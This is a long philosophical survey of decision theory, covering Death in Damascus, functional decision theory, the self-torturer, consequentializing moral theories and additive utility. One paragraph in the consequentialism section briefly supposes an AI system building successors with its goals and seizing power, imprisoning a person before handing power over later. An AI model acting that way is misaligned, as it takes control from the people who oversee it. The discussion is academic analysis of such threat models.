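The hardest cases for causal theory are those in which each act is evidence that another would have been better. In one that Gibbard and Harper took from an old story, a man in Damascus knows that Death has an appointment with him at midnight and is good at predicting where he will be. He can stay or go to Aleppo, and he will survive only if Death goes to the other city.

Suppose Death is right 99 per cent of the time and survival is worth 100. If the man thinks Death will be in Aleppo with probability p, staying has a causal value of 100p and leaving 100 × (1 − p). Once he decides to leave, p rises to 0.99, and staying looks better by 98. If he then decides to stay, p falls to 0.01, and leaving looks better by 98. Evidential theory avoids this difficulty because his chance of surviving is 1 per cent given either choice, so it permits both.

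Jeffrey introduced the idea of a ratifiable decision, one that still looks best supposing the agent has made it. Neither city is a ratifiable choice for the man. But if he can toss a coin that Death can't predict, he has an even chance of surviving, and once he has decided to toss it he has no reason to prefer either city. The coin doesn't help if Death can predict it too.

Brian Skyrms and Eells instead studied what happens if the man adjusts his intentions as he deliberates. Suppose he starts 70 per cent sure that he will leave. He then thinks it 69.6 per cent likely that Death will be in Aleppo, so staying has a value of 69.6 and leaving has a value of 30.4. This makes him more inclined to stay, which makes Death more likely to be in Damascus, and so on until he is equally inclined to do either. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce accept that deliberation can end in this way. Arif Ahmed and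 Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation should settle on an option. Their objection is fair, because the man must either stay or leave.

Andy Egan described a case in which causal decision theory recommends an act that seems clearly wrong. An assassin knows that pulling the trigger would be evidence that he has a brain lesion that ruins his aim. Suppose that hitting his target is worth 10, missing is worth −100 because the target will retaliate, and not shooting is worth 0. He is nearly certain that he won't shoot, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he has the lesion. Causal theory gives shooting a value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so it recommends shooting. But if the chance that he has the lesion, given that he shoots, is 90 per cent, then the value of shooting, given that he does it, is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.

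Shooting is therefore not ratifiable. Not shooting isn't ratifiable either, because if he decides against shooting, he will think that he probably doesn't have the lesion and would have hit the target. J. Dimitri Gallow and David Barnett suggest comparing how badly each act fails. Supposing he shoots, shooting is worse than not shooting by 89. Supposing he doesn't, not shooting is worse by only about 9, so he shouldn't shoot. In Damascus, both cities fail by 98, so the man can choose either.

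This seems the most useful reply, because it gives sensible answers even when nothing is ratifiable. But Jack Spencer argues that it sometimes forbids the act an agent will choose, even when that act has better prospects than any other, given that she will choose it. Gallow himself argues that a theory without this kind of instability must also reject the sure-thing principle. So causal theorists have a convincing account of why eating the chocolate is rational, but they don't yet have a complete rule.

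### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on AI safety, proposed functional decision theory as an alternative to both. They treat an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function whose input is her situation. The agent chooses the output that would have the best expected consequences, counting its effects wherever anyone or anything calculates the same function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicted her choice by modelling her reasoning. If the function's output were "take one box", his model would have had that output too, so the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, as in evidential theory. But the gene doesn't model her reasoning about chocolate, so under functional theory, as under causal theory, she should eat it.

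In the Death in Damascus case, Death will be in whichever city the man's decision function selects, so he gains nothing by travelling and can save the cost of the journey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that Benjamin Levinstein and Soares used functional decision theory to deal with unstable cases of this kind. An agent who follows this theory still maximises expected utility, although it isn't one of the standard decision theories.

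William MacAskill objected to functional decision theory with a case in which a woman must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, who makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion, put a bomb in the left-hand box if and only if she predicted that the woman would take the right-hand one. The woman can see a bomb in the left-hand box, and the predictor has left a note saying it is there. According to functional decision theory, she should take that box even though she will burn to death, because people who would do this almost never find a bomb there and save $100. That may be a reason to have such a disposition, but it seems a terrible reason to take a box with a visible bomb in it.

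A more theoretical difficulty is how to evaluate an output the function doesn't have. If the function's output is "take both boxes", it can't mathematically be "take one box". Stalnaker's account of counterfactuals doesn't help, because it makes every counterfactual with an impossible supposition true. The agent would then be right to think both that taking one box would make her a millionaire and that it would ruin her.

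MacAskill also pointed out that functional theory's advice depends heavily on the predictor's method. Suppose the predictor has no model of the woman's reasoning, but has noticed that people from her town nearly always take one box. Functional theory then implies that she should take both, even if his predictions are just as accurate. As his method gradually becomes more like working through her reasoning, the advice must change at some point, and it is hard to see where.

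### Causal probabilities without expected utility

The question of which probabilities to use is also separate from the question of what to do with them. Someone who prefers Buchak's risk-weighted rule to expected utility can use either kind of probability. With r(p) = p² and a causal probability of a half that the million is in the box, the results for Newcomb's problem are:

| | One box | Both boxes |
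|---|---|---|
| Evidential, expected utility | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Evidential, risk-weighted | 980,100 | 1,100 |
| Causal, expected utility | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Causal, risk-weighted | 250,000 | 251,000 |

Risk weighting can change how much each option in Newcomb's problem is worth, but on the causal version, taking both boxes is still the better choice. It adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so it is better by $1,000 for any risk function. An agent can therefore accept the causal theorists' argument for taking both boxes and still have the Allais preferences.

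### Can decision theory guide an agent?

All these proposals assume that an ideal agent follows some general rule for evaluating acts. According to Buchak (2009), José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* argues that no such theory can at once guide an agent, assess her choices and explain them. For example, a surgeon may give different utilities to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives" when his patient is a murderer. We need both descriptions to explain what he does, but we may need to treat them as one outcome to assess whether he is rational.

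Bermúdez thinks these roles can't be separated, and concludes that decision theory can't perform any of them. Buchak finds this last step less convincing. For example, we can criticise someone for overlooking an option even though she couldn't have considered it in her deliberation. If that is right, a theory may be a good standard for judging an ideal agent's choices even if she doesn't use it to make them.

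### Actions that take time

Sergio Tenenbaum rejects decision theory even as a standard. In *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023), he describes a subway ride to work during which he daydreams until his stop. He could have marked a paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat. If any of these had higher expected utility than daydreaming at any moment, he fell short of decision theory's ideal, yet nothing seems wrong with how he travelled to work.

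His alternative starts from actions rather than preferences. Someone baking a cake has to take means that are together sufficient for baking it, and must not pursue ends incompatible with it. But her end is indeterminate, since it doesn't specify exactly how good the cake has to be or when it has to be ready. Suppose she stops to listen to the radio. One more second of listening never seems to make a difference to the cake, so at every moment she may prefer to go on, but if she always does, she never bakes it.

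Tenenbaum concludes that she is permitted to go back to baking even when she would prefer to listen, and that she must do so often enough to end up with an acceptable cake. No particular second is the last at which she could rationally have stopped listening, so she can be irrational over the whole afternoon without being irrational at any moment in it. On this view, aiming for a good enough result isn't a concession to human limits, because there is no best combination of cake and radio.

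### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn invented a more dramatic example. A woman wears a device that gives her an electric shock, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week she can turn it up by one, permanently, in return for $10,000. She can hardly feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each turn seems worth making. But at the highest settings she would be in agony and would gladly give back all the money.

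Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares this with the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough grains does, so the principle that one grain never matters must be false. In the same way, it must be false that every turn of the dial is worth making for $10,000, even if nobody can say which turn isn't. Elson illustrates this with precise utilities, supposing that each payment is worth 5 and that the badness of the pain at setting n is (4/3)ⁿ. The turn from 9 to 10 adds about 4.4 to the pain, so she should make it. The next turn adds about 5.9, so she should stop at 10.

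Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, points out that economists reason the same way about pollution, which they think a government should allow only until the harm from one more unit exceeds the benefit. He adds that this is little use to the woman, since she can't know in advance what it is like to live with unfamiliar pain and wealth. But that is a limit on her knowledge, and an ideal agent could stop at the point that was best by her own estimates.

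Tenenbaum and his co-author Diana Raffman reply with an example. Suppose a woman's back already hurts as much as the device would at the best stopping point. Someone offers her a large sum, just once, to take part in a study that would make the pain imperceptibly worse. It seems reasonable for her to accept. If so, the pain and the money alone can't make it irrational to turn the dial once more from the same point. Tenenbaum says the difference is that the series of turns threatens her goal of living a relatively painless life, while a single offer doesn't.

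The example is appealing, but hard to accept if her values are precise. If a thousand turns make her worse off overall, and the total effect is the sum of what each turn adds, at least one turn must do her more harm than good. That turn would be a bad deal even on its own, however trivial it seemed. Tenenbaum can reply only that her ends don't fix such exact values, which is plausible for most people. It doesn't follow that an ideal agent couldn't have exact values, or that she would be irrational to maximise their expectation if she did.

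Chrisoula Andreou takes a position between the two. Budolfson explains that she allows the woman to prefer every setting to the one before it, and also to prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000. But the woman must also rank broad categories of outcome, and must not choose from a bad category when a better one is available. So the woman should stop at a setting in the best category, even though she would prefer to go one setting further.

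### Guidance and uncertainty

Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, asks how Tenenbaum's requirement could guide anyone. Someone who intends to read *War and Peace* over the summer has to read enough of it, but on each occasion she may rationally go swimming instead. Tenenbaum also thinks that an author who wastes his first days watching football was rational throughout if he later finds a way of working that produces a decent book. Mayr objects that the author couldn't have known this at the time, so the principle couldn't have guided him then. The objection is less serious for an ideal agent, who could work out an acceptable reading schedule at the start and be sure of keeping to it. But she would then be guided by a plan, which Tenenbaum's theory permits but doesn't require.

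Brunero makes a related criticism in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*. He argues that someone can be irrational about the means to something she intends to do before she has started doing it. Tenenbaum would say that she has already started. For him, intending to get fit next summer is a way of getting fit that begins with a long gap. This seems a strained description of someone who is doing nothing in January to get fit.

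Tenenbaum also argues that following principles isn't enough for ideal rationality. He imagines a coward who sets out to find the Holy Grail, hears that a deadly rabbit guards the path, and immediately stops wanting the Grail. She always takes the means to the ends she still has, but her cowardice limits which ends she can pursue. The same would be true of a coward who maximised expected utility, if her utilities changed whenever she was frightened. This is a good reason to think that no decision theory fully describes ideal practical reason, but it isn't a good reason to think that an ideal agent may violate one.

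Tenenbaum's theory has the most trouble with uncertainty. He holds that someone who doesn't know whether she can become a millionaire can't yet pursue that end, only the end of trying to become one. Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, replies that people who are really trying to do something judge themselves by whether they succeed. A runner who stays out all night before a marathon may still count as trying to finish it, but a rational runner would go to bed, because she wants to finish, not merely to try.

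Tenenbaum does allow ends such as health and wealth to generate preferences, since more money is usually better than less, and he accepts decision theory's treatment of risk for these ends. He would even permit more attitudes to risk than Buchak does, and he thinks the Allais preferences are reasonable because knowing that one will get a million dollars is different from having a very good chance of it. His view is therefore less radical than it first appears. An ideal agent is still uncertain about the weather and the stock market, and on his theory, when her ends are precise enough to rank the prospects, she faces much the same questions about probability and risk as everyone else.

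## Is an ideally rational agent a consequentialist?

A woman who has promised to help a friend move house can keep her promise and still maximise expected utility, even when breaking it would leave everyone better off. This is possible if she gives a low enough utility to outcomes in which she breaks her word. Philosophers use the word "consequentialist" in different senses, so some would call her one because she chooses the act whose outcome she ranks highest, while others would deny it because she doesn't judge her act by its effects.

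### Four meanings of consequentialism

"Consequentialism" can stand for any of these claims:

1. Only what happens after an act matters. *Deontology for Consequentialists*, an essay on LessWrong, treats this as the assumption that consequentialists share. A broken promise is then bad only because of the disappointment and mistrust it causes.
2. Only the whole history matters, including the act itself and everything before it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to count everything that would be the case if someone performed an act as part of its outcome. A broken promise can then make an outcome worse in itself.
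3. The value to promote is the same for every agent. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, defines consequentialism as a theory that ranks options from a neutral perspective. My breaking a promise is then no worse for me than your breaking a similar one.
4. Hammond's condition holds, so decision trees that offer the same consequences lead to the same choices among them.

Expected-utility maximisation implies that only whole histories matter, because outcomes include everything the agent cares about. It doesn't imply that only the future matters, since she may care about a promise she made last week. It also doesn't imply that value is neutral, since she may care more about her own promises than about other people's. It implies Hammond's condition only with further assumptions, such as that her utilities stay the same over time.

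The difference between caring about the future and caring about whole histories matters in a dispute about artificial agents. Some people who work on AI safety expect very capable systems to care mainly about how the world ends up in the distant future. One argument is that a system that wants more humans to be alive will build successors that want this too, whereas a system that only objects to committing murder itself may build a successor without that objection. Others reply that a system could want the world to keep some feature throughout. A system that wanted a certain person to end up with power might imprison him, take power for itself and hand it over later. It couldn't do this if it wanted him to have power continuously, and it would have just as much reason to pass that preference on to its successors. The reply seems right that maximising utility doesn't limit an agent's concern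 to the distant future, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build a system with such a preference.

### Killing one person to stop two killings

Suppose that Anna can kill an innocent person, and that if she doesn't, two other people will each kill someone. A neutral agent in her position might give every killing a utility of −1. Another agent might agree about other people's killings but count her own as ten times worse:

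| | Every killing counts −1 | Her own killings count −10 |
|---|---|---|
| She kills one person | −1 | −10 |
| She refuses, and two others kill | −2 | −2 |

The neutral agent kills and the other refuses, but both maximise utility. The second agent's values are agent-relative, because how bad she considers a killing depends on whether she commits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example in which Abe could break a promise to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. A bystander has no good reason to prefer that Abe break his promise. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he can reasonably prefer the outcome in which he keeps his.

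A weight of ten doesn't make killing absolutely forbidden. If Anna's refusal would lead to eleven killings by other people, refusing would have a utility of −11, and she would kill. A larger weight would raise the number of killings needed to change her mind, but no finite weight would make her refuse in every case.

Now suppose that the two later killings would be Anna's own, because she has swallowed a drug that will make her murderous tomorrow. She can get the antidote only by killing someone today. If each of her killings has a utility of −10, killing today has a utility of −10 and refusing has a utility of −20, so she kills. But someone who thinks it is wrong to kill one person to stop two murders may well think it is still wrong when the murders would be her own. A utility function can represent this view only if it makes value relative to time as well as to the agent. If a killing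 she commits now counts as −100 and one she will commit later counts as −10, killing today has a utility of −100 and refusing has a utility of −20, so she refuses.

Time-relative values can make her plans unstable. Suppose it is Monday, and she knows that on Tuesday she can kill one person to avoid killing two on Wednesday. All three killings are still in the future, so on Monday she would rather kill the one. On Tuesday she will refuse. So if she could settle the matter irrevocably on Monday, she would choose a different history from the one she would choose on Tuesday. This violates Hammond's condition, even though she maximises utility on both days. She could reply that acting on Monday to make a later killing unavoidable is as bad as killing on Monday. That is reasonable, but she would then have to decide which preparations for a killing count as part of it.

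*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* disputes that a prohibition like Anna's requires relative value. It defends "de se consequentialism", on which a neutral theory can include such prohibitions. It argues that moral theories, consequentialist or not, include them by assessing states from a first-person point of view, as in "I kill someone" rather than "Anna kills someone". This may affect which theories we call neutral, but it doesn't affect the calculation in the table, which requires only that Anna treat her own killings differently from other people's.

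### Rewriting moral theories as rankings

The philosopher James Dreier described a simple way to turn other moral theories into consequentialist ones, by including in an act's consequences whatever is relevant to its rightness under the theory. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If it forbids this absolutely, avoiding a broken promise takes priority over everything else.

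Philosophers call this consequentialising a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a theory that says acts are right if they accord with God's will, and that God wants people to obey the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist version ranks outcomes in which the agent violates no commandment above those in which she violates one, and requires her to bring about an outcome that no available alternative outranks. Both theories forbid lying and murder. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that the method works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory.

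It is harder to represent the ordinary view that people may, but needn't, sacrifice their own interests for a greater good. Suppose that you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers with equally bad pain need only one each. Most people would say that you may keep the tablets or give them away. Portmore has described a theory that permits both by ranking outcomes twice. One ranking counts only benefits to others, and the other counts everyone's benefits but gives yours ten times the weight:

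| | Benefit to others | Total, with yours counting ten times |
|---|---|---|
| You take both tablets | 0 | 10 |
| You give them away | 2 | 2 |

An act is permissible unless some alternative beats it in both rankings, so you may do either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the number ten seems arbitrary and the use of two rankings ad hoc. The two rankings work like the pair of functions that represented someone who couldn't compare the army with the priesthood. They describe what is permissible but don't give the agent a single scale whose expected value she could maximise, which is a further problem for anyone who hopes to show that ideal agents have a utility function.

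### Theories that can't be rewritten

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that the method has limits. He defines a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are the ones at the top. He shows that this is equivalent to three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** if two agents had the same worlds to choose from, the same choices would be right for both.
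- **No moral dilemmas:** in every choice, at least one option is right.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in some choice, then y is wrong in every choice where x is also available.

A theory with such a ranking clearly meets all three conditions. To prove the converse, Brown counts y as at least as good as x if y is right in a choice between just the two. Since every choice has at least one right option, any two options are comparable. The main task is to show that this ranking is transitive. Suppose it isn't. Then for some x, y and z, y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, but z isn't at least as good as x.

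1. In a choice between x and z, z is wrong, so x is right. By dominance, z is also wrong when all three are available.
2. If y were right when all three are available, then z would be wrong in a choice between y and z. But z is at least as good as y, so y must be wrong too.
3. If x were right when all three are available, then y would be wrong in a choice between x and y. But y is at least as good as x, so x must be wrong as well.
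4. Nothing is then right when all three are available, which contradicts the condition that there are no dilemmas.

Some familiar theories fail one of these conditions. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights creates dilemmas when every option violates some right. A theory that forbids Anna to kill even to stop two other killings isn't neutral. On such a theory, Anna should choose a world where Bert violates a right over one where she does, but Bert should choose the opposite.

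Satisficing theories, which require only a good enough outcome, violate dominance. Suppose that an option is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best one available:

| Available well-being | Minimum for a right option | Right options |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

In the first choice, 100 is right and 80 is wrong. In the second, 80 is right even though 100 is available.

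Brown argues that agent-relative rankings do not save the rewriting programme from the neutrality condition. The proposal is to rank pairs of worlds and agents, so that everyone maximises the same thing, "the good relative to the agent", much as every runner in a race aims to win. He objects that too many rankings would agree about what each agent should do. Nobody ever has to choose between a world as ranked for Anna and a world as ranked for Bert, so we can change how those two compare without changing what anyone should do. There would then be no single thing that everyone ought to maximise.

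This is a fair objection to the idea of one good that everyone should promote, but it isn't a problem for an account of rationality, because utility functions don't allow comparisons between people. One agent's choices need to satisfy only the other two conditions to fit a ranking. Even these are controversial. Someone who can't compare law with philosophy violates dominance, because she may choose the worse-paid law job over philosophy when those are the only options, but not when the better-paid law job is also available. Sen's guest, who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, also violates dominance.

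### Same verdicts, different reasons

Even when the rewriting succeeds, it may not make the original theory consequentialist. Brown compares the result to hiring someone to paint a red house blue and finding that the painter has built a blue copy next door. He suggests that consequentialists can avoid this objection by defining "the good" as whatever people ought to maximise. On that definition, the original theory was already consequentialist if it implies that people ought to maximise something.

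This reply works, but only because it gives "good" a technical meaning. *Deontology for Consequentialists* explains that the reply leaves out why an act is wrong. Even if all animals with spines have kidneys and vice versa, "has a spine" doesn't mean "has kidneys". Similarly, a deontologist, who thinks acts can be wrong for reasons other than their effects, may refuse to lie because people have a right to the truth. A ranking that puts her lies at the bottom gives the same verdict but doesn't include that reason.

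*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* argues that, even if we can rewrite a theory as a form of consequentialism, the more important question is whether we should. One motive is to avoid utilitarianism's more shocking verdicts while keeping its appeal, which is that it never requires people to choose a worse outcome over a better one. But a deontologist may think that her reasons for rejecting those verdicts matter more than keeping that appeal. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further, arguing that even Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics resist rewriting, because the ranking of outcomes either omits something relevant to their verdicts or includes so much that the result is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

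A successful rewriting shows that a ranking of histories can describe an ideal agent's choices, because that claim requires only agreement in verdicts. To show that she refuses to lie *because* outcomes with lies are worse, we need evidence about her reasons, which the rewriting doesn't provide.

### Absolute prohibitions and risk

Brown sets uncertainty aside by assuming that every act has a definite outcome. Choosing between prospects requires more than a ranking of outcomes, and it is particularly difficult for theories with absolute prohibitions.

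In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) imagine a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, but the skier isn't innocent if he means to kill the ten. How likely must it be that he is innocent for shooting him to be wrong?

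If any chance is enough, we can never shoot him, and we must avoid every act with the slightest chance of violating a prohibition. An agent who reasoned this way would have lexical priorities like Maggie's, minimising that chance and considering everything else only to break ties. If the prohibition instead applies only when we are certain, it will almost never apply.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) describes an intermediate position, the threshold view, on which the prohibition applies once we are certain enough. Suppose that we mustn't shoot if the chance of killing an innocent person is above 10 per cent. Two skiers are each threatening a different group of ten, and each has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent. We should shoot the first and we should shoot the second. But if we shoot both, the chance of killing at least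 one innocent person is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent, so we shouldn't shoot both. Smith and Jackson raise this kind of conflict as an objection to the threshold view.

A deontologist can answer that the prohibition protects each person separately. Neither skier faces more than an 8 per cent chance of being killed while innocent, so we may shoot both. This removes the contradiction and fits the idea that rights belong to individuals. But with a hundred such skiers, we would be almost certain to kill someone innocent, which is an odd thing for an absolute prohibition to allow.

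The threshold view also violates independence. Suppose a skier has a 16 per cent chance of being innocent, so on this view we mustn't shoot him. If a coin toss decides whether the gun is loaded, pulling the trigger has only an 8 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, so we should pull it. But pulling the trigger makes a difference only if the gun is loaded, and then we would be doing what we refused to do before.

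Expected utility theory avoids both problems if killing an innocent person has a finite weight. Let killing an innocent person count as −100, every other innocent death as −1, and the death of a guilty skier as 0. Shooting one skier who has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent has an expected utility of −8, and not shooting has a utility of −10. With two skiers, the figures are −16 and −20, so it is right to shoot both. The prohibition is then no longer absolute, since it would be right to kill an innocent person to save 101 others. This seems the best account of what most people believe about risk, but a true absolutist can't accept it. She has to reject continuity, and she then faces the problems with tiny probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats tiny probabilities as a problem for both consequentialists and non-consequentialists.

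### The case for consequentialist rationality

The most direct argument for consequentialism starts from preference. Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post by Portmore, describes the appeal of ranking the worlds one could bring about and then bringing about the highest-ranked one. If Anna ought to prefer the world in which she refuses to kill, it would be strange to require her to bring about the one in which she kills. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Commonsense Consequentialism*, Portmore thinks consequentialism is fundamentally this conception of practical reason rather than a particular theory of value.

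The argument is persuasive, but it supports only the claim about whole histories. Anna can rank worlds by what she does in them, including what she does now, and still bring about the one she ranks highest.

Nida-Rümelin (2005), in *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik*, considers the argument from coherence the strongest one for consequentialism. If someone's preferences satisfy conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, she seems logically committed to the view that rational action maximises the expected value of its consequences. Ethical consequentialism would then be a natural next step. He rejects the argument but not the conditions, because he thinks a rational deontologist can satisfy them.

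Nida-Rümelin's example is the commandment not to steal. Suppose a man can steal a good meal, buy a poor one or go hungry. He would rather eat well than badly, and rather eat badly than go hungry. But he thinks stealing is wrong, so he prefers buying the poor meal to stealing the good one. His preferences between acts are complete and transitive, and so are his preferences between the resulting states. Nida-Rümelin objects that decision theory usually identifies each act with its consequences, so the acts and the states can't be ranked differently. He says this is true of models like Savage's but not of Jeffrey's, in which "I steal a meal" can itself have a utility.

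He concludes that the man maximises subjective value but isn't a consequentialist. This is right if the theft doesn't count as one of the consequences. If it does count, the man ranks "I eat well after stealing" below "I eat badly after paying", and his preferences fit the claim that only whole histories matter. So the dispute is partly about what "consequence" means. But the example refutes the argument that a coherent agent must judge acts only by their effects.

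### What kind of agent to be

Other philosophers doubt that we should start with outcomes. In *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, Darwall (1986) distinguishes theories of rationality that begin with an end from those that begin with an ideal of the rational person. He uses this distinction to explain a disagreement between David Gauthier and Derek Parfit.

Suppose two farmers could agree to help each other with the harvest. Each gains 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if they never make one. If only one of them keeps it, the cheat gains 4 and the other gains nothing. A farmer who always maximises her own utility would cheat after her neighbour had helped. If he foresees this, he won't make an agreement with her, and she gets 1. Someone disposed to keep such agreements would get 3.

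Gauthier concludes that it is rational to be disposed to keep such agreements, and therefore rational to keep them. His argument relies on the principle that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices that come from them. Parfit rejects this principle. He accepts that it may be rational to acquire the disposition, but thinks each act of keeping an agreement can still be irrational. Causal decision theorists make the same distinction about taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

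Darwall explains that if rationality starts with an end, we can use that end to assess dispositions and acts separately, so there is no reason to expect the two assessments to match. This creates a difficulty for Gauthier, because he recommends a disposition for increasing the agent's utility, and Parfit can ask why we shouldn't judge acts by their utility too. A Kantian theory avoids this question by starting with an ideally self-determining person and deriving rational acts from the principles that would guide her. If she would keep agreements on principle, keeping them is rational even when breaking them would increase the agent's utility.

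The Kantian approach better explains why someone might keep a promise without calculating, but Kantians have to identify the rational person's principles without relying on the value of following them. The approach is also compatible with some forms of consequentialism. If her principles lead to consistent choices, a ranking of histories may still describe what she does, although it wouldn't explain why she does it.

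Nozick proposed extending decision theory itself. In his lectures *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, he argues that one act can stand for many. Suppose that a cigarette would give a smoker pleasure worth 5 and do harm worth 1, but that a lifetime of smoking would be 500 worse for her than a lifetime without it. The cigarette is worth smoking if she considers it alone. But if she adopts the principle "never smoke another cigarette", this one stands for all the others, and smoking it then seems 500 worse for her than not smoking it.

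Nozick thinks that this is partly a matter of evidence and causation, since breaking the principle once makes her more likely to break it again. But he also believes that acts can have symbolic utility, which means that an act can acquire the utility of something it symbolises even if it doesn't bring that thing about. He suggests that some people support certain drug laws because the laws symbolise reducing drug use, and would keep supporting them despite strong evidence that they don't work. Acting morally may symbolise being a rational creature who gives laws to herself, or being on the side of what is valuable.

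*Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008) connects this idea with Ramsey's method of measuring utility. The method relies on "ethically neutral" propositions, whose truth the agent doesn't care about in itself. Someone who attaches meaning to a coin's landing heads will value a bet on heads for more than the prizes. The article compares symbolic utility with the value of such non-neutral propositions.

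Whether symbolic utility conflicts with consequentialism depends on how it works. If a man washes his hands to express his wish to be free of guilt, and he values expressing it, the outcome can be described as including that expression. But if washing simply acquires the utility of being free of guilt, he values the act for something it doesn't achieve. Nozick asks why, on this second account, the man doesn't wash his hands all the time, and answers that his guilt may ease for a while or that other needs, such as hunger, may become more pressing. The account might well describe a compulsive hand-washer, but it is harder to believe of an ideal agent, who would know that she was still guilty after washing. She could still care about what her acts express, and about being the kind of person who keeps her word, and maximise expected utility over histories that include both.

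## Evaluating the parts separately and adding

Someone who ranks whole histories may judge each one as a whole or score its parts and add up the scores. Adding works for the woman looking for a flat only if she can decide how many points the light deserves without knowing the rent.

### When a ranking becomes a sum

Some parts of an option are separable from the rest if a person's ranking of them, with the rest held fixed, is the same whatever the rest are. In *Separability*, Weirich (2015) describes a diner who prefers ham sandwiches to beef ones whether or not they have cheese, and prefers to have cheese with either meat, so meat and cheese are separable from each other. Gloves aren't separable in this way, because someone who has a left glove wants a right one, and vice versa, so the ranking of the second glove depends on the first.

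An additive representation is a utility function for the whole that is a sum of functions of its parts. With three parts, it has the form

U(x, y, z) = f(x) + g(y) + h(z)

If a function like this represents her preferences, every group of parts is separable from the rest, because whatever she holds fixed adds the same amount to both options and cancels out. The economists Gérard Debreu and William Gorman proved that the converse holds when at least three parts matter to her, the parts can occur in every combination, and her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Continuous here means that her preferences never jump when the parts change very slightly. Under these conditions, if every group of parts is separable from the rest, her preferences have an additive representation.

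It isn't enough for each part to be separable on its own. Suppose that a woman values an evening out by multiplying the quality of a concert by its length in hours, then adding the quality of the dinner:

| | One-hour concert | Three-hour concert |
|---|---|---|
| Music 5, dinner 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Music 3, dinner 4 | 7 | 13 |

Better music, a longer concert and a better dinner each improve her evening, whatever the rest of it is like. But she would accept somewhat worse music for a better dinner only if the concert is short. Music and dinner together are therefore not separable from length, and no sum of separate values for the three parts represents her preferences.

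With only two parts, the only groups are the parts themselves, so separability is a much weaker condition. Imagine someone who values each slice of ham at 1 and each slice of cheese at 1, and adds another 1 for every slice of ham that he can pair with a slice of cheese. He always wants more of both, so they are separable. He is indifferent between 4 slices of cheese with no ham and 2 of ham with 1 of cheese, since both are worth 4. He is also indifferent between 2 of ham with 8 of cheese and 4 of each, since both are worth 12. If a sum f(ham) + g(cheese) represented his preferences, then

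- f(0) + g(4) = f(2) + g(1)
- f(2) + g(8) = f(4) + g(4)

Adding these equations and cancelling gives f(0) + g(8) = f(4) + g(1). He should therefore be indifferent between 8 slices of cheese with no ham and 4 of ham with 1 of cheese, but the first is worth 8 to him and the second 6. The Thomsen condition rules out this pattern by requiring the third indifference whenever the first two hold. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* explains that theorems about two parts need this condition as well as separability.

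Debreu and Gorman's assumption that the parts can occur in every combination is also strong. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, point out that how much of a durable good someone can use later depends on how much she uses now. They prove a theorem that doesn't need this assumption, for options that we can set out as a table of quantities. Suppose the rows are goods and the columns are days. If each row and each column is separable, more of anything is better, and some technical conditions hold, then the value of the table is the sum of the values of its individual cells. This is surprisingly restrictive, since someone who judges each day's shopping separately and each good's supply over the week separately can't think that milk on Monday makes coffee on Monday more valuable. Mongin and Pivato remark that people who reject additive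 value can read their characterisation of it as an impossibility theorem.

### Products and minimums

Some rankings that don't seem to be based on sums can be expressed as sums on a different scale. Suppose a student must pass two exams to get a university place, and the results are independent. Her chance of a place is xy, where x and y are her chances of passing each exam. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, her chance of a place is 0.4, and if they are 0.6 and 0.7, it is 0.42. Since log(xy) = log x + log y, we can rank the two cases by adding logarithms instead. The totals are about −0.40 and −0.38, so the order is the same. This method works provided that neither chance is zero.

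Changing the scale can't turn a minimum into a sum. Someone with x left shoes and y right shoes has a number of pairs equal to the smaller of x and y. If she has one left shoe, a second right shoe adds no pairs, so g(2) would have to equal g(1) in any sum f(x) + g(y). But if she has two left shoes, a second right shoe adds a pair, so g(2) would have to be greater than g(1).

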